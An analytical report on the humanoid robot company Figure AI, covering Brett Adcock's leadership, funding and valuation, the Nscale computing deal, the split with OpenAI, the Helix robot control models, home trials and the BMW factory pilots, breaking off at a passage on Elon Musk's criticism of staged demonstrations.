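# The leadership of Figure AI, Brett Adcock's humanoid robot company

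## Who runs Figure AI and who pays for it

Figure AI, based in San Jose, California, makes humanoid robots, which have legs, arms and hands and are built to work in places designed for people. Brett Adcock, an entrepreneur from Illinois, founded the company in 2022 and is still its chief executive. At the end of June 2026, the company had about 600 employees and about 740 robots in operation.

Adcock argues that because doors, stairs, shelves and tools fit the human body, a robot with roughly the same shape could move from job to job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. "The world was built for humans," he told TIME. Figure is aiming for general-purpose labour, meaning one machine that can learn many jobs, whereas a conventional factory robot repeats one. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes the long-term goal as a personal humanoid for every human on the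 planet, starting with commercial customers and then moving to households.

The company has shown three generations of robot. Figure 01 was a prototype with its cables on the outside, where engineers could reach them. Figure 02, from August 2024, moved the cables into the limbs and the battery into the torso. Figure 03 followed in October 2025. It is about 1.7 metres tall and has a camera in each hand and soft, washable coverings meant for use around people. Adcock said in May 2026 that the design of Figure 04 was final. Since February 2025, Figure has used its own vision-language-action model, Helix, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

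### Adcock and his other companies

Adcock studied business at the University of Florida, and his earlier companies were not in robotics. In 2013 he co-founded Vettery, an online marketplace that matched job seekers with employers. The Adecco Group, a staffing company, bought it in 2018 for $100 million or $110 million, depending on the account. Also in 2018, he co-founded Archer Aviation, which develops electric air taxis. Archer went public on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and raised $858 million before it had made any commercial flights. Adcock resigned from Archer in 2022 and founded Figure in May of that year.

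Like Archer, Figure raised very large sums from investors years before its product could earn much. This is normal for aircraft and may turn out to be normal for humanoids. Adcock's record is therefore better evidence of his ability to raise money and recruit engineers (Figure's early staff came from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple) than of his ability to run a mature manufacturer.

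Adcock has two other companies. Cover, founded in 2023, is developing a system to detect weapons and prevent school shootings, using technology licensed from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Hark, founded in 2025, works on AI models and new devices for using them. Adcock paid for Hark himself at first. In May 2026 it raised $700 million, nearly as much as Figure raised in its first three years, at a valuation of $6 billion.

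Figure depends on Adcock, who no longer puts all his money and attention into it. The effect on the company is hard to measure from outside. Hark is the more likely source of trouble because it needs AI researchers and computing power, as Figure does, and Adcock has to divide his time between them. But Figure's robots improved and its production rose while he was setting up Hark, so any harm has not been obvious.

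### The executives and the board

The two most important engineers below Adcock are Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, and Corey Lynch, a former Google robotics researcher who leads the work on Helix. Jerry Pratt, a specialist in walking robots, was Figure's founding chief technology officer and its most senior roboticist. He left in 2024, before Figure released the first version of Helix, and co-founded Persona AI, another humanoid robot company. Some business directories still list him as Figure's chief technology officer.

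Little is public about who can overrule Adcock. As a private American company, Figure does not have to publish its accounts, its shareholders or the votes attached to each class of share. One director, whom press coverage identifies only as Hill, has spoken about the company's fundraising.

Adcock probably owns around half of Figure, judging by his fortune, which Forbes put at $23 billion in October 2026. If all of that were Figure stock, he would own about 59% of the $39 billion company. If it also included all of Hark, which is valued at $6 billion, his Figure stake would be about 44%. Forbes may discount private shares, in which case his true stake would be higher. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, and investors often negotiate vetoes over particular decisions, so a stake of that size makes control likely but doesn't prove it.

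### The funding rounds

Adcock has said that he put in the bulk of Figure's initial capital, according to the news and analysis site OODA Loop. He reportedly invested $20 million of the $70 million raised in the company's first large round, in May 2023, which is less than a third. Both can be true if he meant the months before that round, when he was financing the company almost alone, but it is unclear how much he spent in that period.

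| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Principal investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $70 million | not disclosed | Parkway Venture Capital (lead), Adcock |
| February 2024 | $675 million | $2.6 billion | Microsoft, Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Intel, OpenAI, Amazon's venture fund |
| September 2025 | over $1 billion | $39 billion | Parkway Venture Capital (lead), Brookfield, Nvidia, Macquarie, Intel, Qualcomm, Salesforce, T-Mobile |

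OpenAI came in as a partner as well as an investor in 2024, in an arrangement that lasted about a year.

Figure AI's valuation rose fifteenfold in 19 months, from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025. If the $2.6 billion includes the money raised in that round, the 2024 investors bought about a quarter of the company. The 2025 investors paid considerably more in total for about 3%.

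Sources give different totals for how much Figure has raised. OODA Loop cited data from PitchBook, which tracks private companies, listing $2.34 billion raised, including a $1.5 billion round in February 2025, and a valuation still at $2.6 billion. The $1.5 billion was probably a round still under negotiation. Fortune (2025) put the total at just over $700 million in April 2025, which matches the first two rounds without the $1.5 billion. Since the September round, the total usually given is about $1.9 billion.

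An October 2026 Forbes profile, *Figure's Brett Adcock Sold Investors A Humanoid Future. Now He Has To Build It*, describes how Figure filled that last round, and 周 (2026) summarises it in Chinese in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*. Figure was seeking money at a valuation of $38 billion before the new investment. The summary gives the target as $15 billion, which must be a slip for $1.5 billion, since a $15 billion round would have valued the company at $53 billion, not $39 billion.

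The term sheet reserved $1.2 billion of the round's $1.5 billion target, or 80%, for two little-known venture firms, Parkway Venture Capital and Align Ventures. Neither firm had the assets to pay for its share, so both made up the difference with special purpose vehicles. In these vehicles, a manager pools money from many people in a legal entity that buys shares in one company. The investors own part of the entity, and the manager usually deals with the company on their behalf. Align accepted investments as small as $100,000.

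Pools are a common way into sought-after private companies, and there is nothing improper about using them. But if Parkway and Align filled their allocations in full, corporate investors such as Nvidia, Brookfield and Qualcomm can have supplied only a small part of the billion dollars. The list of investors is therefore weak evidence that companies which had studied Figure supplied most of the money. Investors in the pools relied heavily on what the managers gave them. One memo to these investors projected $9 billion in yearly recurring revenue from 100,000 robots deployed over four years, or $90,000 per robot per year at the pricing assumed at the time. Figure had yet to build those robots. Expected fleets at two large customers, BMW and UPS, were central to the argument for the higher valuation.

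Figure also tried to control who else could sell its shares. Employees and early investors in a private company sometimes sell their stock through brokers on the secondary market. By April 2025, while the large round was still open, Figure had sent cease-and-desist letters to at least two brokers who were promoting its shares without authorisation. Private companies often restrict such sales, and an unauthorised broker may be offering shares it can't deliver. But the letters also discouraged trading on the secondary market, the only other place where a price for Figure's shares could have appeared.

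By October 2026 Figure was reportedly raising money again. According to 周, a director told Forbes that the company was completing an extension of the 2025 round worth "billions of dollars" and that the next full round would come at a much higher valuation. Figure would not confirm that it was raising money. In the same week, IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion. The valuation was again about $38 billion before new money.

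An extension sells more shares on the terms of an earlier round, so an unchanged price is normally expected. Figure's unchanged asking price is still informative because, in the intervening year, the company had introduced a new robot, released a new version of Helix and gone from small batches to hundreds of machines. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) still gave $39 billion as the latest valuation.

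### A $3.5 billion promise on $1.9 billion raised

In September 2026 Figure made a commitment larger than all the money it had raised. Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power for AI, agreed to supply it with Nvidia chips for training Helix. Figure described the deal as an initial commitment of $3.5 billion and said it intended to go beyond $6 billion and use up to 100,000 chips. The first chips are due in Barstow, Texas, in the second half of 2027. *Nscale Figure deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale is also buying a stake of undisclosed size in Figure.

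*Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) compares that commitment with the $1.9 billion Figure has raised. The $1.6 billion difference understates the shortfall, because Figure has been spending since 2022 and expected to put about $1 billion over the following year into Index, its platform for collecting training data from human workers.

Timing is part of the answer, because no large payment is due on signing and cloud suppliers normally charge for computing as they deliver it. The payment schedule is not public, but if Figure paid in equal parts over five years, the bill would be $700 million a year, starting in late 2027. Adcock has talked of leasing robots to households for about $600 a month, or $7,200 a year. At that price, Figure would have to lease out about 97,000 robots to cover the computing bill, with nothing left over to build the robots or pay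 staff. At the $90,000 a year implied by the investor memo, it would need about 7,800. Figure had built roughly 1,000 robots by October 2026, and it is unclear how many of them earn anything.

For the first years, the money would have to come mostly from investors. An extension worth billions would cover those years, and an extra $1 billion from Nvidia would cover well over a year on the schedule above. The commitment seems to be a bet that Figure can keep raising money. If it can't, the outcome depends on unpublished terms, such as whether Figure may delay, shrink or resell its share of the computing.

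Critics call this kind of deal circular. Nvidia owns stakes in both Figure and Nscale. Money that Nvidia invests in Figure can go to Nscale to pay for computing, and Nscale spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. Dina noted warnings from some on Wall Street that such deals make demand look larger than it is. Koetsier adds that Nscale had a motive too, because it was preparing to go public and a large signed contract helps with that.

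The motive is real but probably small. Nscale had $103.4 billion in active and contracted business on 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The Figure deal came three days later, by the date in Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026), and would add a little over 3%. More worrying, only about $2.6 billion of the total in the filing was active, so Nscale still has to build most of what it has sold. Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026) also reported that the company's $44.6 billion project for the AI company Anthropic still lacked committed financing in November. Figure's plan to train larger versions of Helix therefore depends on both Figure and Nscale raising money.

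### What the $39 billion measures

In September 2025, some investors bought about 3% of Figure at a share price that implied a post-money valuation of $39 billion. A post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by all the shares in the company, including the new ones. The $39 billion therefore includes the other 97% of Figure, which nobody was buying, at the same price per share.

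Investors have risked over $1 billion on Figure AI, which is some evidence of its prospects. That money pays for engineers and factories whether or not the valuation was sensible. A high valuation also lets Adcock raise a lot of money while giving up little of his stake, which is one reason he probably still controls the company.

Figure's valuation is poor evidence of what its robots can do. It reflects hopes for what fleets of humanoids might earn in the 2030s, and investors can hold those hopes without having seen one robot finish a paid shift. It also overstates what the whole company would sell for, because it multiplies the price investors paid per share by the total number of shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them their money back first if a sale goes badly. Ordinary shares lack that protection, but the calculation values them the same.

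A better test would be a large investment by someone who had examined the company and had nothing to sell to it. Nvidia's proposed $1 billion would not quite meet that standard, since the company could spend part of the money on Nvidia's chips.

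## The OpenAI deal, its end, and Figure's own tests of Helix

OpenAI joined Figure's February 2024 funding round, and the two companies agreed to build AI models together for Figure's robots. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI invested $5 million, about 0.2% of Figure's valuation at the time, and had considered buying Figure. The agreement probably mattered more to both companies than the money, because Figure had no language model to match OpenAI's and OpenAI had closed its own robotics team in 2021.

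In March 2024 Figure released a video in which a man asked Figure 01 for something to eat. The robot handed him the only food on the table and explained its choice aloud while clearing away rubbish. An OpenAI model interpreted the camera images and the conversation and chose which behaviour to run, while Figure's own neural networks moved the arms and hands. Figure 02, released that August, could hold a spoken conversation through its microphones and speakers, using models that Figure had trained with OpenAI. OpenAI therefore mainly contributed speech, language and some visual reasoning, and Figure did not depend on it for movement.

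On 4 February 2025 Adcock announced that he was leaving the agreement. In a statement quoted in Gadget Review's *Figure Unveils Helix*, he said that Figure had achieved a breakthrough in end-to-end AI for robots, "built entirely in-house". End-to-end means that one learned system turns camera images into movements, with no hand-written steps in between. Adcock argued that language models were becoming a commodity and that controlling a robot's body at speed was the harder problem. He believed that Figure could not outsource its AI, just as it could not outsource its hardware.

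Helix came out 16 days later, and Machine Heart, a Chinese AI publication, presented it as the reason for the break. Figure could hardly have built the model in 16 days, so it must have developed Helix while the agreement was still running. The design also supports Adcock's point about commodities, because the part of Helix that understands language started as a free model that anyone can download. (By the same token, "entirely in-house" was an exaggeration.)

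There are other possible explanations for the split. OpenAI was becoming a potential competitor. It had begun hiring for robotics again in 2024 and had invested in another humanoid maker, 1X, and The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had discussed building a humanoid itself. Four days before Adcock's announcement, OpenAI applied for a trademark covering a long list of possible products, including humanoid robots. Companies often list products they never make, so the application is weak evidence of a plan, but Figure still had reason to be wary of sharing its work with OpenAI. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, notes that the split coincided with Figure's push for its next funding round. A robot company with its own AI can attract investors more easily than one that relies on a supplier.

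Adcock's technical reasons have the best support, since Helix did replace what OpenAI had supplied. But he could have had all of these motives at once. The public account of the break comes from him, and OpenAI does not appear to have responded to it.

OpenAI probably still holds its shares, because ending a development agreement doesn't cancel an investment and no sale has been reported. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists OpenAI's venture fund among the investors in the September 2025 round, possibly by mistake. Figure's announcement of the round did not name OpenAI, and Sacra's list also includes Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, who had both invested in 2024, so Sacra may have carried over names from the earlier round.

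### How Helix works

A robot's AI has to be both knowledgeable and fast, and these goals conflict. In one of Figure's tests, a robot asked to pick up "the desert item" had to work out that this meant a toy cactus. A model large enough to do that needs more than a tenth of a second for each answer, but a hand closing on a glass needs corrections far more often. Figure's solution, described in its February 2025 report *Helix*, was to run two models at once on separate chips inside the robot.

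The slow model runs 7 to 9 times a second. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and an instruction in ordinary language, and condenses what matters for the task into a single list of numbers. The fast model combines the latest list with the newest camera image to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. If an object slips, it can adjust the grip without waiting for the slow model's next update. The fast model also estimates how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to chain behaviours together.

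Figure trained the two models on about 500 hours of camera and joint recordings from robots that people were steering remotely. Figure then used another AI model to write the instruction that would have produced the actions in each clip. It trained both models together, so the slow one learned to pass on the information that the fast one needed. Figure said that robots running Helix could then pick up thousands of household objects that were new to them, but it gave no success rate.

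Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a later version for handling packages, which added a short record of the robot's recent positions and a basic sense of touch so that the robot could correct a bad grasp in mid-movement. The original Helix controlled only the upper body. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presented a larger change, extending control to the legs. Controlling both together is difficult because lifting something shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hands can reach.

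Helix 02 handles this with a third network underneath the other two. The fast model now sets targets for every joint, and the new network turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright. The new network learned by imitating recordings of human movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Figure varied the simulated conditions so what it learned would carry over to real robots. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

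| Part of Helix | Job | Size (parameters) | Updates per second | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | interprets the scene and the instruction | 7 billion | 7–9 | internet images and text, then teleoperation |
| Fast model | sets target positions for the body | 80 million | 200 | about 500 hours of teleoperation |
| Balance layer (Helix 02) | keeps the robot upright and drives the motors | 10 million | 1,000 | over 1,000 hours of human movement |

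The sizes of the slow and fast models, and the 500 hours, are those of the original Helix.

Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. The robot performed 61 actions in a row with nobody steering it remotely. According to The Decoder, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The video is good evidence that the robot can do the task, but one successful run doesn't show how often it fails. Helix 02 had also learned from data collected in the place where it would work, so each new kitchen might have required new data, which would be unworkable for a company that hopes to put robots in millions of homes.

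### Paying people to film their chores

Collecting data by teleoperation is slow because every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Video of people doing chores can be collected without a robot. In *Project Go-Big* (2025), Figure announced that it would collect such video with Brookfield, an investor in the company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure also reported that robots trained only on first-person human video could find their way through cluttered rooms.

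Figure then tried to buy more data, but according to its *Introducing Index*, no vendor could supply enough at the quality and variety Helix needed. So Figure built its own app, tested it without publicity for four months and launched it as Index in August 2026. Through the app, Figure pays people around the world to film themselves cooking, cleaning, stocking shelves or working in factories. In *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Bet*, Koetsier calls it a gig marketplace. By the launch, users had uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or roughly 94 cents per video.

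At that point Index was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, so it needed about 17 minutes to collect as many hours as the first Helix had learned from. Much of this material may be useless, so software filters out poor clips, analysts look for users who are cheating, and Figure discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of tasks before training. Figure has committed to spend $1 billion or more in the year after the launch, but that covers computing as well as data, so Index alone should cost less.

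The drawback of human video is that people's bodies differ from robots' and a camera doesn't record how hard a person grips. Figure is betting that a model trained on enough human video will need only a little extra data for each task. Helix 2.5, released on 17 September 2026, was Figure's first large public test of that idea.

### The test in 30 homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in them. When he announced the results, Adcock (2026) wrote that "the holy grail for robotics is being able to generalize". The fullest account is PyTorchKR's Korean-language *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

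Figure calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robots, though the chores were not. Figure had trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, using data from other places. It had collected no data in the 30 homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the data for the three chores, using an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. Figure did not change the three versions between homes.

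Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed. There was no partial credit. The robot had up to one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. The totals don't show how many of the 183 failures ended that way, which would be useful to know because a robot that someone has to stop may be dangerous rather than just slow.

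Figure also ran the trials with a comparison model that had the same design and the same training for each chore but had never learned from Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13–15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
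| Making a bed | pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval around the 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. But they took place in only 30 homes, about 14 in each, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table could cause several failures in the same home. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same home would widen the interval to about 49% to 64%.

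All-or-nothing scoring understates how well the robot handles individual objects. If each toy were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of clearing about 14 toys would imply a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% per towel. But a household wants whole chores done, and usually more than one. If success at one chore had no effect on the others, the robot would have about a 17% chance of tidying the toys, folding the towels and making the bed in one visit. At its average success rate, it would have about a 6% chance of completing five chores in a row. To do that half the time, it would need an 87% success rate per chore.

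Two people in the industry criticised the results within days, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, a rival maker of home robots, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that Figure's robot failed nearly half the time. His company had reported success in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because each of its attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robotics company Synapticon, argued that the results prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalise at all, because a system that generalises should work everywhere, every time.

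Zhao's criticism is the better one. Ensslen's definition treats any unreliable robot as one that can't generalise, even if it is just as unreliable in a home it was trained in. Some evidence suggests that this is true of Figure's robots. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes matched the success rate that Helix 02 had achieved at a single site where Figure had collected training data, with half as much data for the chores. If that comparison is fair, Figure's robots are unreliable at these chores even in places they have trained for, so the unfamiliar homes were not the main cause of the failures.

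### Whether more data will fix it

The comparison between 237 successes and 35 is the strongest evidence for Index. Both models worked under the same conditions, so easy homes or generous scoring would have helped both. 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind, so the scorers presumably didn't know which model was running.

But the comparison model was a weak baseline. It was trained only for the chores, whereas Helix 02 had started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The test therefore shows that starting from Index is much better than having no earlier training, but not how much better it is than the older, cheaper starting point.

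It is also unclear how well Helix 2.5 would do chores that are less common in Index. 爱范儿 reports that no chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of the Index training data, but 1.9% of a single day's uploads at the August rate would be about 800 hours, before filtering. Helix 2.5 might do much worse on a chore that few people film.

Figure also tested the effect of more data by training models on four amounts of Index data, each double the one before, and keeping everything else the same. With each doubling, the models made smaller errors in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the first three results to forecast the fourth and, 极客公园 reports, missed by 0.54% of the whole range. The company calls this a scaling law, the term for the steady, predictable gains that persuaded AI companies to spend heavily on larger language models.

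The forecast was impressive, but it covers only three doublings. It also concerns prediction errors, and reducing those matters to a household only if the robot finishes more chores as a result. A robot can predict almost every movement well and still fail a chore by dropping the last toy. Figure's trials compare a model trained on Index with one that wasn't, so they can't show whether twice as much data would raise the 56% to 60% or to 80%. The multibillion-dollar computing deal with Nscale depends heavily on how much the extra data would help.

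Tests by Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots, make the general idea more plausible. The company tested its π0.5 model in unfamiliar homes in April 2025, well before Figure's test. When it removed the training data that other robots had collected in many different places, success in one set of tests fell from 83% to 57%. Its data came from robots and Figure's comes mostly from people, so the result supports using varied data more than it supports using human video.

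Adcock has already moved on to a harder goal. By December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., he was promising robots that could work for hours in homes they had never seen. Helix 3, the successor to Helix 2.5, will have to come much closer to that. Hours of work could mean dozens of chores, and a robot that succeeds at 95% of its chores would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 without a failure.

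### How far to trust Figure's own test

Figure chose the homes, supplied the toys, towels and bedding, ran the robots and decided whether to publish the results. As far as is known, it also scored the trials. There are still reasons to take the results seriously. Figure set out strict rules and reported results for each chore, and a company inventing a success rate would probably have picked one higher than 56%. The test is much better evidence than the dishwasher video because Figure counted the failures.

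The choice of homes is the main weakness. 极客公园's reporter, who was otherwise impressed, thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Homes that people rent out are often tidier and emptier than homes where families live, and Figure's robots may do worse among the usual clutter, children and pets. So the 56% is probably too high for ordinary homes, though nobody outside Figure can say by how much.

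Adcock also posted roughly four hours of video from the homes, which lets outsiders check how the robots moved but not confirm the success rate. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so unless Figure sped up the footage, the video leaves out many of the successes and perhaps most of the failures.

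An outside test would need Figure's cooperation, because Helix is the company's own model and runs on its own robots. Figure could lend a few robots to a university or testing laboratory, which would choose the homes, run the same fixed version of Helix 2.5 and record every time a person stepped in. A 40% success rate would be lower than Figure's but stronger evidence that the robots can work in strangers' homes. A rate close to the comparison model's 8% would suggest that most of Figure's success came from its choice of homes.

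## What customers, reporters and public trials show about Adcock's claims

Nobody outside Figure has repeated its test in 30 homes, but BMW has had Figure's robots in its own factory. On 18 January 2024, the two companies announced a commercial agreement to try humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which employs about 11,000 people. EVXL's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025) describes the agreement as "milestone-based", meaning it would proceed in stages. Neither company disclosed the price or the duration.

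In BMW Group's announcement of its first test of Figure 02, in 2024, Adcock said the robot could do a wide range of complex tasks "fully autonomously". He also told TIME that it could do 80% to 90% of the manual tasks people do, but it went on to do one task at BMW.

### The "fleet" at Spartanburg

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune asked BMW about this, spokesman Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working at any time, and that it was practising outside production hours. Its job was to lift sheet-metal parts from a container and place them on a fixture, where other robots would weld them.

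The robot began doing the same job during production sometime in March. At the end of that month, Adcock posted a video of it, saying "This isn't a test". A second Figure robot stood idle beside the first.

Wilson would not tell Fortune whether several robots were taking turns. 周, summarising the later Forbes profile, says a second robot was there to take over while the first charged. Adcock could therefore just about defend the word "fleet". "End-to-end operations" is much harder to defend, because no Figure robot was doing production work at BMW in February.

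Figure did not answer Fortune's questions before the article came out in April 2025. Adcock then threatened to sue for defamation, but according to The Mimic's *Figure AI and the $39 Billion Question*, no lawsuit has surfaced. This doesn't prove that Fortune was right, since companies drop such threats for many reasons, including cost. Stronger evidence is that Fortune's account came from Figure's own customer, which had little reason to understate the project.

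Figure had responded to a reporter with lawyers before. Poulson (2024), in *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms*, describes how Figure's lawyers demanded that he delete material they called confidential. He took his article down while he looked for a lawyer. Figure may have had a valid claim, but threats like these probably discourage some reporting on the company.

### What Figure 02 achieved

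The pilot became more substantial after the Fortune article. In early 2026 BMW Group confirmed that Figure 02 had moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and had helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3s. BMW also said movements trained in the laboratory had carried over to the factory faster than it expected.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the same totals and explains the job in more detail. Each cycle involved loading three parts, to within 5 millimetres, in 37 seconds. The whole cycle, including the welding robots' share, could take no more than 84 seconds. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts makes 30,000 cycles, or one per car, so the robot's contribution to each car was probably to put three pieces of metal in place for welding.

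The totals average 72 parts an hour, or one cycle every 150 seconds. A line running without a break at the required 84 seconds per cycle would handle about 129 parts an hour, so the robot averaged 56% of that rate. The robot may not have caused the difference, since production lines stop and the 1,250 hours may include time spent waiting for parts. In *The Future is Humanoid* (2025), a podcast interview, Adcock said that the robot's time for the task had fallen from four minutes to 40 seconds, which is close to the required loading time.

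BMW and Figure both describe ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of work, but BMW says the deployment lasted ten months and Figure says eleven. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime", so the full shifts seem to have covered only part of the deployment.

The robot did useful work, but not much of it. If a person doing the job costs BMW $40 an hour (an assumed figure), 1,250 hours of labour is worth $50,000, before subtracting the cost of the engineers who looked after the robot. To be worth the $90,000 a year implied by Figure's investor memo, a robot would have to replace about 2,250 hours of that labour every year, slightly more than one full-time worker provides. It could do that by working two shifts, but only if it was reliable and kept up with a person.

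Reliability data is the main thing missing from the published results. Figure set targets of more than 99% of cycles loaded correctly and no human interventions in a shift, but it did not publish the rates it achieved. Figure said that the forearm failed most often, and that it redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03 as a result. Months of work in a real factory reveal faults that a demonstration wouldn't, so the pilot was valuable to Figure whatever BMW paid for it.

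### The return to BMW in 2026

In June 2026 BMW announced a second project, this time with Figure 03. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes the new job as sequencing. The robot would take unsorted parts from large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers needed them. This is harder than loading a welding fixture because the robot has to tell parts apart and handle them however they lie. BMW did not say in the press release how many robots were involved.

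Adcock promoted the project with a video of Figure 03 robots pulling heavy carts through the plant. In October, Forbes published BMW's description of the project, which was far more modest than his:

| | Adcock's account | BMW's account |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at the plant | six to eight | two or three |
| Robots in the video | four | one did the work; the other three took no part |
| Type of project | BMW was probably paying for all the robots | a non-production test |
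| Status in October 2026 | Figure was working to deliver more robots | the test was over and no Figure robots were running |

According to 周, BMW also told Forbes that Figure had sent five to ten employees to make sure filming went smoothly. Timing could explain some of the differences, since robots may have been added or removed. But Adcock told Forbes only that he was "pretty sure" BMW was paying, which is odd for a chief executive talking about his best-known customer.

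BMW's press release had also made the project sound bigger than it was, by using the word "deploying" for Figure 03 without saying that this was a non-production test. BMW likes to present itself as a leader in factory technology, so its press releases warrant some scepticism too. Its answers to reporters' specific questions are more reliable, because they made its own project look smaller.

BMW told Forbes that it and Figure were still evaluating humanoids and exchanging experience, but it has not committed itself to Figure. It chose AEON, a robot from its long-standing supplier Hexagon, for its first European pilot, at its Leipzig plant. AEON has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels. This slightly weakens Adcock's case for human-shaped robots, although legs matter less on a flat factory floor than on the stairs of a house.

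The Forbes profile also includes an account of Figure's split with OpenAI that contradicts Adcock's. According to 周, OpenAI said that Figure had repeatedly missed agreed delivery dates and failed to give its researchers the hardware and software support they needed. OpenAI says it concluded that Figure was not a viable partner and told Adcock it would put more into its own robotics work. Figure rejects this and says it ended the agreement because its own team was making faster progress. Each company says it chose to leave, and there is no good way to tell which is right without their correspondence.

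### Other customers

UPS was the other large customer in Figure's pitch to investors, but no signed contract between them is public. A spokesperson for the union representing UPS drivers told Forbes that UPS had not notified the union of any test of Figure's robots. The union says UPS must give notice of any test that could affect workers. A small trial away from the workforce might not require notice, but a working fleet in UPS depots almost certainly would.

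Modern Robotics & A.I. lists Catalyst Brands, a retail group, as a named customer. That is stronger evidence than a report of talks, but it is unclear how many robots Catalyst has or whether they do paid work. In the 2025 podcast interview, Adcock also said Figure had got robots working at an unnamed logistics company in under 30 days. That would be impressive, but nobody can check it without knowing the customer.

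So BMW is the only customer known to have used Figure's robots in regular production, and by October 2026 it had none running.

### Robots built and robots earning money

Figure has made much more progress in manufacturing. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November 2026, about 13 months after unveiling the model. Adcock told employees that each one cost 90% less than its predecessor, Figure 02. He gave no dollar figure, and the company built Figure 02 in small numbers, which is always expensive. Still, building a thousand humanoids in about a year requires solving many problems with parts, assembly and testing.

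Most of these robots are probably still at Figure. In a mid-November interview reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., Adcock spoke of "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. If he meant they were physically there, few can be with customers. Figure can use robots on campus to test Helix and collect data, but they bring in no revenue.

Adcock also told employees that Figure had more than $2 billion in cash. That is more than the $1.9 billion it had publicly raised since 2022, much of which it must have spent. If he is right, some of the new funding a director described in October has probably arrived, because robot leases could hardly account for the difference.

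### The livestream and the contest with an intern

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages. It also held a ten-hour sorting contest between a robot and a human intern, which the intern narrowly won.

A livestream is better evidence than an edited video because the company can't show only its best takes. Viewers could see whether the robots kept working for hours, count packages and look for mistakes. But they could not tell whether anyone was helping the robots remotely, how much maintenance went on off camera, or whether the packages were as varied as those in a real depot. A depot's own records of errors and stoppages would be better evidence than video of any length.

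The narrow defeat was a good result for Figure. A robot that almost keeps up with a person for ten hours could get more done in a day than the person, since it can go back to work after charging or hand over to another robot. But the intern may not have been a fast sorter, and an experienced warehouse worker might have won easily. Package sorting also suits robots unusually well, because it involves repeating the same few movements all day in one place. The contest is fairly good evidence that Figure's robots could be useful in warehouses, but weak evidence that they could be useful in homes.

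### The argument with Elon Musk

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, said at a summit on 18 November 2026 that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table.

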